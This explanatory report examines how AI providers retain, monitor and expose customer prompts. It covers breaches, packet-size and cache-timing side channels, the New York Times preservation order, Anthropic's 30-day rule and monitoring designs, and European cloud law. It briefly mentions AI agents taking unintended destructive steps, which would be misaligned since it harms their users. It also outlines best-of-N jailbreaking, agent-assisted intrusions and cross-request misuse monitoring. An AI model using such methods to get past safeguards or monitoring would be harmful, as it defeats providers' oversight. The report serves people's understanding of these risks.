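| Seriousness | A "wake-up call" for every American company | Cathedral overstated the implications for national security |

Anthropic says that the researchers did not reach Claude users' conversations, its source code or its model weights (the parameters of its models). Cathedral's description of what it obtained does not include conversations with Claude either. Anthropic also says that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and that it cut off access the same day. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that Anthropic has no evidence that anyone else used the flaws.

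Both companies had reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells security and has raised $160 million from investors. One of its founders, Gavin Kliger, was the Pentagon's chief data officer and reportedly had a part in the Pentagon's falling-out with Anthropic (Yildirim, 2026, *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*). Anthropic, meanwhile, has customers to reassure. If its account of the failed direct attacks is right, that is mildly good news for its customers, since a well-funded team with AI agents spent days attacking Anthropic's own software without success, though a patient attacker would spend longer.

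A customer's exposure here was limited to the records Anthropic's business departments held about it, which ZDR does not cover. The transcripts could matter more than the contact details if any came from sales calls, where customers explain what they want a model for.

### What an encrypted answer gives away

Encryption hides an answer's text from anyone watching the network, but not its length. A chatbot usually streams its reply, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. Each piece travels in its own encrypted packet, and a longer piece makes a longer packet.

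If each word is sent in its own packet with 80 bytes of fixed overhead, and each letter or space takes one byte, an answer that starts "You should see a doctor" would produce packets of 83, 87, 84, 82 and 87 bytes. An eavesdropper who subtracts the overhead gets 3, 7, 4, 2 and 7, the length of each word with the space before it. Thousands of other phrases fit those five numbers, but far fewer texts fit a sequence of several hundred.

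An earlier attack by Weiss and colleagues tried to reconstruct answers from token lengths. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes an attack that tries to identify only the prompt's topic. A program learns from the sequence of packet sizes and the pauses between packets, then sorts new conversations by topic. The pauses are informative partly because some servers produce several tokens at once when the next words are easy to predict, so an answer's timing depends on its content. The attack works even against providers that send tokens in groups, which obscures the length of individual words.

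In the case of the analyst with the failed logins, an eavesdropper could not recover the payroll password this way, but might learn that someone at the company was asking in the middle of the night about an intrusion, days before any public announcement.

The reliability of such a guess depends on how common the topic is among the people being watched. The table below uses invented numbers and assumes in every row that the program recognises 90% of the conversations on the chosen topic.

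| Whom the observer watches | Conversations on the topic | Other conversations wrongly flagged | Correct flags per 100,000 conversations | Wrong flags | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on a large network | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Everyone on a large network | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| One person already under suspicion | 1 in 10 | 1% | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |

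An observer who searches a whole network for a rare topic needs a program that almost never raises a false alarm, but a much cruder program is enough to monitor one law firm or one journalist. Traffic analysis therefore poses the greatest risk to people whom somebody already has a reason to watch.

Providers can pad each packet with a random amount of filler so its size no longer follows the length of the text. Padding uses more bandwidth and doesn't change the timing or number of packets. Sending tokens in larger groups gives an eavesdropper fewer measurements, though *Whisper Leak* found grouping alone was not enough. Sending packets at fixed intervals would remove the variation in timing, but the text would reach the reader more slowly.

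Customers can also avoid streaming, since a program that calls a model through an API can usually request the whole answer in one piece. An eavesdropper then sees little more than the answer's total size and the time it took. These still reveal something, and Zhang and colleagues built an attack that uses the total number of tokens, which they inferred from the response time. Waiting for the full answer annoys a person at a screen but doesn't matter for a job that summarises logs overnight.

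Self-hosting prevents this leak only while the traffic stays inside the building. If staff reach the organisation's server from home, the streamed answers cross the internet, where an eavesdropper can take the same measurements, so the server needs the same padding.

### Fast replies from a shared cache

The other leak comes from caches that several customers share. The model starts its reply sooner when it can reuse a cached opening, so an outsider can submit a suspected text and time the reply. An unusually quick start suggests that somebody else sent that text recently. A provider cannot stop this by leaving cache hits out of its usage reports, because the outsider can still time the reply. *Whisper Leak* credits Zheng and colleagues with a timing attack on shared caches.

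Reply times also vary with how busy the servers are, so a single quick reply is weak evidence. Repeating the test does not confirm the result, because the outsider's first attempt puts the text in the cache and makes the next reply quick too. A standard form with one unknown field is more at risk than free text, since an outsider can guess the few possible versions.

Separate caches, such as those that Microsoft keeps for each Azure subscription, remove the leak between customers. The provider must then process the same prompt opening again for each customer, but this probably adds little computation, because most long repeated openings come from a single customer's own application. A provider could also keep one pooled cache and delay the quick replies until they take as long as ordinary ones, which would save computing power but give up the speed.

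A customer who does not trust the provider's arrangements can start each prompt with a random string. This prevents outsiders from matching the prompt, but the customer loses the discount for cached text. The same leak exists on a self-hosted server shared by several departments. There the person timing the responses is a colleague, which may still matter if one of the departments is personnel.

### How often thieves take hosted prompts

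No one can yet estimate how often hosted prompts are stolen. None of the four break-ins is a confirmed case of a hostile party stealing customers' prompts. In three, the intruders were researchers who reported what they found, and in the fourth, hostile attackers stole a contact list from Mixpanel.

The absence of reported thefts is weaker reassurance than it sounds, even if every theft became public. Suppose ten large providers had each gone two years without one. If each provider's yearly risk were *p*, the chance of this record would be (1 − *p*) to the power of 20, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 14%. By the usual statistical standard, the record is therefore compatible with a yearly risk of roughly one in seven per provider. The true risk may be far lower, but a record this short cannot establish that.

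Many thefts would also never become public. A thief who copies a database leaves the original where it was, and someone who wants a competitor's source code has no reason to announce the theft. Traffic analysis leaves no trace on the provider's machines. European law requires companies to report breaches of personal data, but this duty does not cover a stolen design document with no names in it. Surveys of breached companies do not make up for the missing reports, because they can include only companies that know someone broke in.

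Security researchers choose targets for reasons mostly unrelated to risk. Wiz examined DeepSeek because R1 was in the news. A small firm that resells models to hospitals attracts less attention, and its databases may stay exposed for longer. Even a reliable breach rate for the large providers would not be enough to decide where to run a model, because an organisation would also need the rate for its own servers, and companies seldom publish that.

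An organisation can estimate the size of a possible loss without knowing how likely it is. If its staff send 200 prompts a day and the provider keeps a full 30-day log, an intruder who copies that log gets 6,000 prompts. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the same intruder would get the prompts being processed at that moment and any data the provider keeps under the exceptions. Shortening retention reduces the damage by the same proportion whether thefts are common or rare, so it is one of the few precautions an organisation can justify without knowing the theft rate.

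The future risk may also be higher than past incidents suggest, because AI has made breaking in easier. Hacktron needed three days and Cathedral's agents half a day, and criminals have the same tools. Yildirim describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who reportedly used agents running on DeepSeek's models and Anthropic's Claude Code to attack more than 1,200 business websites over several weeks, and got into more than 100 of them. Ordinary businesses like these seldom have an AI laboratory's security staff, but an organisation that runs its model in-house has to defend it against the same attackers.

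## A court order and a vendor's rule on keeping prompts

A short retention period protects customers only while the provider keeps to it. In May 2025 a court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep conversations it had promised to delete. In June 2026 Anthropic chose to launch its strongest models without the zero data retention (ZDR) that many of its business customers had negotiated.

### The order to keep deleted conversations

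The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied its articles to train models. Eight regional newspapers and the Center for Investigative Reporting, a non-profit newsroom, brought similar suits, and a federal court in New York hears the cases together. These publishers also claim that people use ChatGPT to read articles without paying, and the conversation logs are the obvious place to look for proof. But when a ChatGPT user deletes a conversation, OpenAI removes it from its systems within 30 days.

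The publishers suspected that someone who had used ChatGPT to get around a paywall would be more likely than other users to delete the conversation. In January 2025 the court refused to make OpenAI preserve everything. On 12 May the publishers accused the company in a letter of destroying data in response to the lawsuit. The next day Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise delete, with no end date.

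In the objection it filed three weeks later, OpenAI (2025) called the accusation false and complained that the order had come before it could answer. It argued that nobody had produced evidence of users deleting conversations to hide what they had done, and that the publishers could sample the tens of billions of conversations it kept anyway. It also argued that the publishers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data was irrelevant to their claims. Wang's concern still had some force. If the people who copy articles are also the ones who delete, a sample of what remains will understate the copying, and nobody can measure by how much once the deleted conversations are gone. She asked for a way to compare the deleted and retained conversations and left the order in force meanwhile.

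That reasoning did not fit the API. A company that uses OpenAI's models through the API cannot delete individual log entries, so it cannot hide evidence of evading a paywall. Wang kept the API within the order anyway, and OpenAI preserved business prompts for four and a half months.

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and every API customer without a ZDR agreement, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with ZDR. Wang clarified at a hearing on 27 May that the order excluded Enterprise customers, but another judge might decide differently. ZDR customers were excluded because OpenAI had no log of their prompts to preserve. To cover them, a court would have had to make OpenAI start recording prompts, which is a much bigger demand than telling it to stop deleting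 them.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the dispute by agreement between the two sides. OpenAI's duty to keep new data stopped on 26 September 2025, but it must keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It must also continue preserving the logs of accounts linked to about 90 web domains that the publishers named, wherever the users are. Most of the names suggest small news and aggregation sites, but the list also includes the Deccan Herald, an Indian newspaper, and Parler, a social network. An organisation can therefore lose its ordinary deletion terms because of a lawsuit between other parties.

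OpenAI said in October 2025 that the data it still held dated from April to September 2025, and that only a small, audited legal and security team could open it. The period probably starts before the order because conversations deleted in April were still awaiting removal on 13 May. An American firm that used the API without ZDR that summer should assume that OpenAI still has its prompts unless told otherwise by OpenAI.

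### The sample of 20 million

The conversations the publishers obtained came from elsewhere. The publishers had asked for 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. OpenAI proposed 20 million anonymised ones, then tried to hand over only those that touched on the plaintiffs' works, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026.

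Anderson Kill's *Special Edition* (2025), a law firm's newsletter, describes the sample as consumer ChatGPT logs from December 2022 to November 2024. The logs are older than the preservation order and presumably survived because nobody had deleted them. Lifting the order therefore did not help the users whose chats were in the sample.

OpenAI argued that the judges had given too little weight to its users' privacy. According to the National Law Review, Wang considered that privacy sufficiently protected because the sample was a small fraction of the tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order governs what the parties may do with the material. OpenAI adds that both Wang and the Times pointed to Anthropic's willingness to produce five million of its users' conversations in a separate case. Removing names has the same limits here as in the masked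 server log, since a business plan pasted into ChatGPT can still be read after the company's name is removed. The access controls probably protect the plan better than removing names does, because OpenAI designed them to stop the Times's side from copying or printing anything irrelevant to the case.

In March 2026 Wang also told OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting ChatGPT logs and concealing tools that could search them.

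By September OpenAI was using the sample it had resisted handing over as evidence in its favour. Its expert found 24 verbatim copies in the 20 million conversations, about one in 830,000, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. The experts for the Times and the regional newspapers found nearly the same rate. That rate makes it hard to argue that ordinary users often get whole articles out of ChatGPT. The sample does not test the publishers' theory about deleted conversations, because those were the ones most likely to be missing from it.

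All sides have asked the judge to decide the main questions without a trial. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers were still waiting for a ruling at the start of November.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30-day retention for models it calls Covered Models, whose abilities make misuse more dangerous. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Claude Mythos 5 and its successors, which are open only to approved partners, and Claude Fable 5 and its successors, which anyone can buy. The Fable models share Mythos's underlying model and add safeguards, particularly against help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

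The rule affected organisations with ZDR, which had to switch retention on before they could use the new models. They could do this for one workspace, a separate area of their account, and keep ZDR in the others and on older models. Nothing changed for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept, or for businesses on ordinary terms. Anthropic's staff cannot read the retained text by default, but if an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can open it. Each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless the text has been flagged or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. Flagged text can be kept for up to two years.

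Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies the rule by arguing that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Its clearest example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly reworded versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. Suppose a filter stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts. The chance that at least one of 500 versions gets through is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. A program that checks each request separately and then discards it cannot detect the repeated attempts.

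This example is weaker than it looks, because under ZDR Anthropic still kept the results of its safety classifiers, though not the text, so it could presumably count how often an account set them off. The argument is stronger for attacks in which every request looks harmless. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described someone asking about the weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Neither conversation alone contains anything for a classifier to flag, and nobody can compare them later unless the text has been kept.

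Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives two further reasons. A thief with a customer's stolen access key may send requests that look ordinary individually and odd only against the customer's usual pattern. AI agents can also take destructive steps that nobody intended during a long task, even without an attacker. Stolen keys give customers their own reason to want monitoring, since the thief would be acting in their name and on their account.

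Anthropic has not shown that 30 days is the right retention period. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the company argued for keeping data "for a meaningful period of time" without defending a particular number. If an attacker waited five weeks between steps, no 30-day window would contain two of them, though few attackers are likely to wait that long.

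### What customers objected to

Many customers accepted the security argument but still could not use the models. A company that lets Anthropic hold its data has to list Anthropic as a supplier that holds client data, notify every client and amend contracts. It may also have internal rules on how such suppliers store and audit the material. Regulations often strictly limit who may see privileged legal papers, non-public financial information or drug safety reports, and Anthropic's reviewers are not among them. So these customers mostly accepted that somebody should check suspicious activity, as long as that person worked for them.

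The objection was weaker for customers who bought Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, where the retained text stays with the cloud company. If a firm already kept its files there, no new party held its data, but the firm still lost the assurance that no copy of the text existed.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests for AI models, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have meant leaving its private questions with Anthropic. Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers reviewed the terms, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*. It still sold the model to customers through Foundry, its service for building AI applications, which is consistent with the restriction because each customer judges the terms for its own data. Microsoft also had a commercial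 reason to be wary, since it was cancelling staff licences for Anthropic's coding tool and moving its developers to a rival tool from its subsidiary GitHub, though TechRadar thought this was probably unrelated to the restriction.

In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic had predicted that customers used to zero data retention would dislike the rule and that it could lose business if its competitors kept no data. This is some evidence that the safety argument was sincere, since a company interested only in revenue would have had little reason to annoy its best customers.

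### The quarrel over know-how

Some executives thought the labs wanted the data for themselves. In July 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Alex Karp, head of the data-analysis company Palantir, warned businesses against relying on the leading AI developers. Nadella argued that customers pay twice, "once with money, and again with something even more valuable", meaning the knowledge they must reveal to get a useful answer. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) reports the underlying fear that a company's methods will reach its competitors through a future model, or that a lab will build a competing product.

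OpenAI says it does not train on business customers' data unless they opt in. Anthropic says it has never trained on such data without explicit permission and never will, and that training was not the purpose of the 30-day rule. If the labs keep these promises, business customers' data will not be used to train future models without their permission, but customers have no direct way to check.

Restrictions on training do not fully answer the fear that a lab will build competing products, because a lab can learn from its customers without training on their text. OpenAI's terms, for example, allow it to classify business data to understand how people use its services. If a lab found that insurers spend most of their prompts on claims letters, it would know which product to build next without exposing any single insurer's secrets. Forlini reports that many data-security experts suspect the labs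 of gathering such insights. To prevent this, a customer would need a contract term that also limits what the provider may do with usage statistics.

Nadella and Karp also had a commercial interest in their warning. Microsoft competes with the labs for business customers while reselling their models, and in April 2026 it loosened its ties with OpenAI when the two dropped revenue-sharing payments and made Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology non-exclusive. Palantir sells software that companies use alongside models, so it presumably benefits if customers see the models as replaceable. Their warning applies to any company that hosts a model, including Microsoft, which would see the same prompts if a customer moved to its cloud.

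The labs depend on the trust of the same customers. Forlini writes that OpenAI saw an opening after Anthropic's announcement in June. She also found companies turning to open-weight models they can run themselves. Rob Gregory, who heads information security at the advisory firm Optiv, told her that running them brings "a significant amount of responsibility".

### Checking prompts that the customer stores

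On 19 August OpenAI announced that it would continue to offer ZDR on its most capable models and previewed Private Safety Processing, a way to look for patterns across requests without keeping customers' text. It planned to start rolling this out in September. On 1 September Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, designed with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators class as globally important. Anthropic also softened its rule after twelve weeks by letting eligible customers use Fable 5 under ZDR until the system was ready. A public beta opened in November, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*.

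Both designs move the stored text out of the provider's hands while leaving the search for misuse to the provider's software. Under Anthropic's system, the analyst's question about failed logins would go through these steps:

1. Claude processes the prompt and returns an answer. The usual classifiers check this one exchange as it happens.
2. The service writes the prompt and answer to storage in the employer's own cloud account, encrypted with the employer's keys. Anthropic and its cloud partners keep no copy once the transfer is complete.
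3. Automated monitoring reads the stored exchanges from a rolling period together. It looks for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, for signs of stolen credentials, and for agents acting beyond what their users intended.
4. If it finds a worrying pattern, it creates a Safety Case, an alert that contains neither prompts nor answers.
5. The employer's security staff collect the alert from their storage or through an API, look up the exchanges it concerns and decide what to do.

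Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that on Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the monitoring, so the data never leaves that company's environment. Support for Microsoft Foundry was still to come in late November. The monitoring is free, but customers pay their cloud company for storage and have to staff the alert queue. For most of them, staffing will probably cost more than storage.

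OpenAI's design differs mainly in who learns of a problem. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated systems that search related exchanges on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store the text of these exchanges, encrypted with keys only the customer holds. When the systems find a risk, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI gets the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to restrict the account.

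| | Standard 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | Anthropic, or Amazon or Google on their own services | The customer, in its own cloud account | The customer, or OpenAI under the customer's keys |
| Who can read it | Automated systems, and approved reviewers if flagged | Automated systems and the customer | Automated systems and the customer |
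| What an alert reveals | Reviewers can open the flagged text | The customer gets a Safety Case without the text | OpenAI gets a category and severity; the customer gets the full alert |

A label alone may not be enough to judge an account fairly. A security firm that tests its clients' defences will produce traffic that looks like an attack, because it is carrying out attacks its clients have authorised. If OpenAI restricts the firm's account, the firm can appeal by sharing the relevant conversations, but its contracts may forbid that, leaving it to choose between keeping its access to the model and keeping its promise to clients.

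Sending alerts to the customer works when the customer is the victim, as with a stolen key or a runaway agent, but does little if the customer's own management is behind the misuse. Anthropic limits the system to organisations it has approved, which reduces this danger, and keeps its ordinary classifiers running on all traffic.

### Exceptions that remain

ZDR still has gaps at both companies, beyond the stored files and cached data that OpenAI's customers already had to watch for.

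- OpenAI's exception for images of possible child sexual abuse stays, because American law requires providers to report them.
- Anthropic's ZDR agreements allow it to keep prompts and answers where it needs them to comply with the law or combat misuse, and it retains the classifier results in every case.
- Anthropic's agreements cover its API and products that run on a company's own API key, such as Claude Code. Beta products fall outside them.
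- The temporary ZDR on Fable models is for eligible customers' internal business use, and Anthropic can modify or withdraw it.
- A business that does not qualify for either arrangement can use Fable only with 30-day retention.
- OpenAI does not offer ZDR on consumer ChatGPT plans, whoever the user works for.

### What the customer must still trust

A customer that holds the encryption keys can cut off the provider's access and record each time the provider uses it. But the monitoring software cannot work unless it can read the text. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that the software has to decrypt the text wherever it is stored, so a promise that employees cannot see the data does not cover the company's systems.

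The customer therefore has to trust that the software, including later versions, reports only what the provider has described. An update could add a field to the alert or widen the search without changing where the data is stored. As under ordinary ZDR, the customer also has to trust the provider to discard its own copy once the model has answered.

When the two companies announced these systems, customers had little technical evidence for judging them. DeepLearning.AI found that neither had published an independent audit or its criteria for what counts as a cyberattack. Anthropic did not say how long its rolling window was. OpenAI promised a technical paper for September. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the company's work on privacy infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that confidential computing and remote attestation, in which hardware certifies which program is running,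 can provide stronger guarantees than a policy. He lists software updates, appeals and whom to trust among the remaining challenges.

According to DeepLearning.AI, neither company has addressed another question raised by the preservation order: whether a court could obtain logs on a customer's servers in a lawsuit against the AI company. American courts can require a party to produce documents in its "possession, custody, or control". A plaintiff could argue that a provider whose software reads a customer's storage every day has some control over it. The provider would answer that the customer owns the account, holds the keys and can end the access at any time. That seems the better argument, though no court appears to have ruled on the question.

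The customer's own legal risk is clearer. The newer systems give the customer a searchable archive of what its staff asked and what the model answered, whereas under ordinary ZDR that text may not exist anywhere an hour later. The customer's opponents in any lawsuit can ask for the archive, and a company already in litigation may have to stop deleting it, as OpenAI did.

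## European public bodies and American-owned clouds

American law also applies the "possession, custody, or control" test to data that an American company stores abroad. An American order can therefore cover a European government's files even if the government rents the company's computers in Paris. France argued about this for seven years over one health database. In 2026 it made rules requiring cloud companies that hold the state's most sensitive data to be legally out of reach of foreign governments.

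### A health database on Microsoft's servers

The Health Data Hub (Plateforme des données de santé), which France created in 2019, gives researchers secure online workspaces for studying the country's health records. According to Emirates 24/7, the government chose Microsoft's Azure cloud for the platform without a competitive tender. The platform wanted its own copy of the national database of health-insurance reimbursements, but the CNIL, France's data-protection regulator, refused to approve a permanent transfer of the full database because of the reach of American law.

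The lack of a copy slows research because the platform's staff have to send code to the national health insurer, which then extracts the data for each study. The platform's director, Hela Ghariani, explained this under oath in April 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 33*, 2026).

In October 2020 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, declined opponents' request to stop the platform from using Azure. It accepted that American authorities might one day demand the data from Microsoft, but it noted that Microsoft stored the data in the EU, that nobody had shown such a demand was imminent, and that researchers needed the platform during the pandemic. The court told the platform to keep strengthening its safeguards with Microsoft.

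Olivier Véran, then health minister, promised that year to find a new host within 18 months. In a written question published by the Assemblée nationale, a deputy later complained that the promise had not been kept and that the CNIL had accepted Microsoft as a host for health-insurance data in December 2023. The CNIL's approval covered only one project, EMC2, not the whole database. By April 2026 the platform had more than 250 projects on Azure.

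### What the GDPR requires of a ministry

Suppose a ministry wants to use a hosted model to summarise applications for disability benefits. It contracts with the Irish subsidiary of an American company, which runs the model in a Paris data centre. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats the ministry as the controller of the files and the provider as its processor.

Article 28 allows the ministry to use only processors that offer "sufficient guarantees" that they will comply with the GDPR. The contract must require the provider to follow the ministry's documented instructions, bind its staff to secrecy, submit to audits, and delete or return the files when the service ends. The provider may depart from those instructions only if EU or member-state law requires it. An American warrant does not meet that condition, so a provider that obeyed one would break its contract and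 probably the GDPR.

Article 32 requires security that fits the risk, taking into account the available technology, its cost and the harm a leak could do. It lists encryption as an example but does not require it. Disability files describe people's illnesses, so the ministry needs strong protection, but it must decide for itself what is enough and be ready to defend that decision to a regulator.

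Articles 44 to 49 restrict transfers of personal data out of the European Economic Area, which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Storing the files in Paris is not a transfer just because the provider's parent company is American. A transfer happens if a support engineer in Seattle opens a file, or if a moderator in the Philippines reviews a flagged prompt, as OpenAI's subcontractors may do. Such a transfer needs a legal ground:

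- **An adequacy decision (Article 45).** The European Commission finds that a country protects personal data well enough, and data may then go there without further permission.
- **Safeguards (Articles 46 and 47).** The sender usually adopts standard contractual clauses, a text that the Commission has approved. A corporate group can instead get a regulator's approval for its own binding rules.
- **Exceptions (Article 49).** These cover cases such as a lawsuit or an important public interest. Regulators read them narrowly, and a public authority using its official powers cannot rely on consent, so they do not suit routine work on thousands of files.

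Under Article 48, European law recognises a foreign court's order to hand over personal data only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty, though another legal ground may still permit the transfer.

### Schrems II and the framework that followed

In July 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield, the adequacy decision then in force for American companies. The judgment is known as Schrems II after Max Schrems, an Austrian campaigner who had complained about Facebook's data transfers from Ireland to the United States. The court found that American surveillance programmes collected more of Europeans' data than was strictly necessary, and that Europeans could not challenge this in an independent court.

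The court kept standard contractual clauses valid but required the sender to check whether the law of the receiving country allows the recipient to honour them. If it does not, the sender must add protection or stop the transfer.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded in 2021 that if the sender encrypts a backup and keeps the keys in Europe, a foreign agency that seizes the backup cannot read it. But where the authorities' powers go too far, the board could not think of any technical measure that would protect data in a cloud service that has to read it. A hosted language model is such a service, because it has to read a file to summarise it.

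The Commission adopted a new adequacy decision, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. It covers American companies that certify they follow its rules, so the ministry can send data to a certified company without assessing American law for itself. The framework depends on a 2022 executive order by President Biden that limits intelligence gathering to what is necessary and proportionate and provides for a court to review complaints from Europeans.

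Philippe Latombe, the French deputy who chaired the parliamentary inquiry that questioned Ghariani, challenged the framework in the EU's General Court, which dismissed his case in September 2025. In January 2025, President Trump had removed the Democratic members of the US privacy oversight board, leaving it without enough members to act. The judges did not have to weigh this because they assessed American law as it stood in July 2023. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice.

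A ministry that relies on the framework needs a fallback, since a later president can revoke the executive order that supports it and the EU's courts have already struck down two earlier adequacy decisions for the United States. Even if the framework lasts, it only makes transfers lawful under European law, and an American company remains subject to American warrants.

### An American order for files in Paris

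The CLOUD Act of 2018 ended a dispute between Microsoft and the US government over a warrant for emails stored in Ireland. Microsoft had won in an appeals court in 2016, and the government had taken the case to the Supreme Court. Under the act, a communications or cloud provider subject to American jurisdiction must, when ordered to, produce data it controls, wherever the data is stored. A European company with enough business in the United States could also receive such an order.

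If American prosecutors wanted the ministry's disability files, the steps would be roughly these:

1. The prosecutors persuade an American judge that the files probably contain evidence of a crime, and get a warrant.
2. They serve it on the parent company. If the parent can retrieve data from its Irish subsidiary's systems, it has control of the files.
3. The company can ask the judge to cancel or narrow the warrant. The act provides a special procedure for conflicts with foreign law, but only for countries that have signed an agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia have. The EU has not, so the company would have to rely on an older doctrine under which judges weigh the interests of both countries.
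4. The judge may forbid the company to tell the ministry.
5. If the company loses, it can disclose the files and risk a GDPR fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, or refuse and face penalties for contempt of court.

Intelligence agencies use a different law, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. It lets them compel providers to help obtain the communications of foreigners outside the United States, without a separate warrant for each person. Schrems II was mainly about this kind of surveillance.

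With zero data retention (ZDR), a cloud provider would have little stored data to hand over under a warrant. It could still be ordered to copy future prompts as they arrive, if American law allowed such an order in that case.

### Microsoft's testimony and the case for American providers

In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, to guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never reach American authorities without France's explicit authorisation. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reported that he could not. Microsoft has to comply with a valid American court order.

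Carniaux added that no European company or public body had been affected since Microsoft began publishing reports on government requests in 2013, according to ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act*. Microsoft challenges requests that it considers abusive or invalid.

This record is stronger evidence than the shortage of reported thefts from AI providers, because a company knows which court orders it has answered. But outsiders cannot fully check the claim, because American law lets companies publish the number of national-security requests they receive only in broad ranges. The record also covers years in which the US government had little reason to seek European ministries' files. If relations worsened, requests could become more common without any change in the law.

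The CLOUD Act is less unusual than its critics suggest, because the EU claims a similar power. Since August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has let judicial authorities in one member state order a provider that serves European customers to produce data wherever the provider stores it. The French objection still stands, because a French ministry has some say over European law through its own government and courts, and none over American law.

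Security was another reason to stay with Azure. Ghariani told the inquiry that the platform uses up to three separate protections against each serious risk, and that these depend on advanced cloud features. Between 2023 and 2026 she saw European companies add or improve several of these features, including tools for managing encryption keys and controlling access. If that is right, an earlier move might have lowered a rare legal risk but raised the everyday risk from hackers. Supporters of a move could reply that European companies had less reason to build those features while the state was buying from Microsoft.

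### What contracts and encryption can achieve

If the ministry still prefers the American company's model, it can rely on the contract for some duties and on encryption for others.

| Duty or risk | Contract | Encryption with keys only the ministry holds |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, deleting files, allowing audits (Article 28) | Meets it, if the provider keeps its word | Does not replace the contract |
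| Protecting stored files from thieves (Article 32) | Sets the standard and who pays for failure | Meets most of it |
| A legal ground for transfers (Articles 44 to 49) | Standard clauses can supply one | Supports the clauses where foreign law is weak |
| An American order for stored files | The provider can promise only to resist and, if allowed, to tell the ministry | Leaves the provider with nothing readable |
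| An American order for text the model is processing | Does not stop it | Does not stop it, because the model needs readable text |
| A French ban on providers exposed to foreign law | Does not meet it | Does not meet it |

In March 2021, the Conseil d'État considered a challenge to the use of Amazon's cloud for booking Covid vaccinations. The booking company, Doctolib, had left the encryption keys with a trusted third party in France, and Amazon's contract committed it to contesting foreign demands for data. The court found these safeguards sufficient for appointment data, which did not include patients' medical reasons for getting a vaccine and which Doctolib deleted after three months. Using a language model to read disability files would be harder to defend, because the files describe illness and the model has to process them unencrypted. Confidential computing might solve part of this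 problem.

Masking may also change the ministry's legal position. In September 2025 the Court of Justice held that data with the names removed might not count as personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. Latombe told Ghariani that the Commission had taken up this idea in its Omnibus proposal to simplify EU rules. The idea would help a ministry that sends short, uniform records, but it would help much less with a disability file, in which a rare illness, a former job and a small town can together identify one person. Ghariani was wary of relying on it and prefers synthetic data, which are artificial records that match no real individual.

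### Where French law forbids an American host

Neither the GDPR nor Schrems II bans American-owned providers from hosting European data. France went further with Article 31 of its SREN law of May 2024, which applies when state administrations, their agencies and certain public interest groups put "particularly sensitive" data in a private company's cloud. Data falls into this category if it is legally secret or necessary for an essential task of the state, and if a breach is likely to harm public order, public safety, health, life or intellectual property. The provider must protect such data from access by foreign authorities unless European or member-state law authorises that access.

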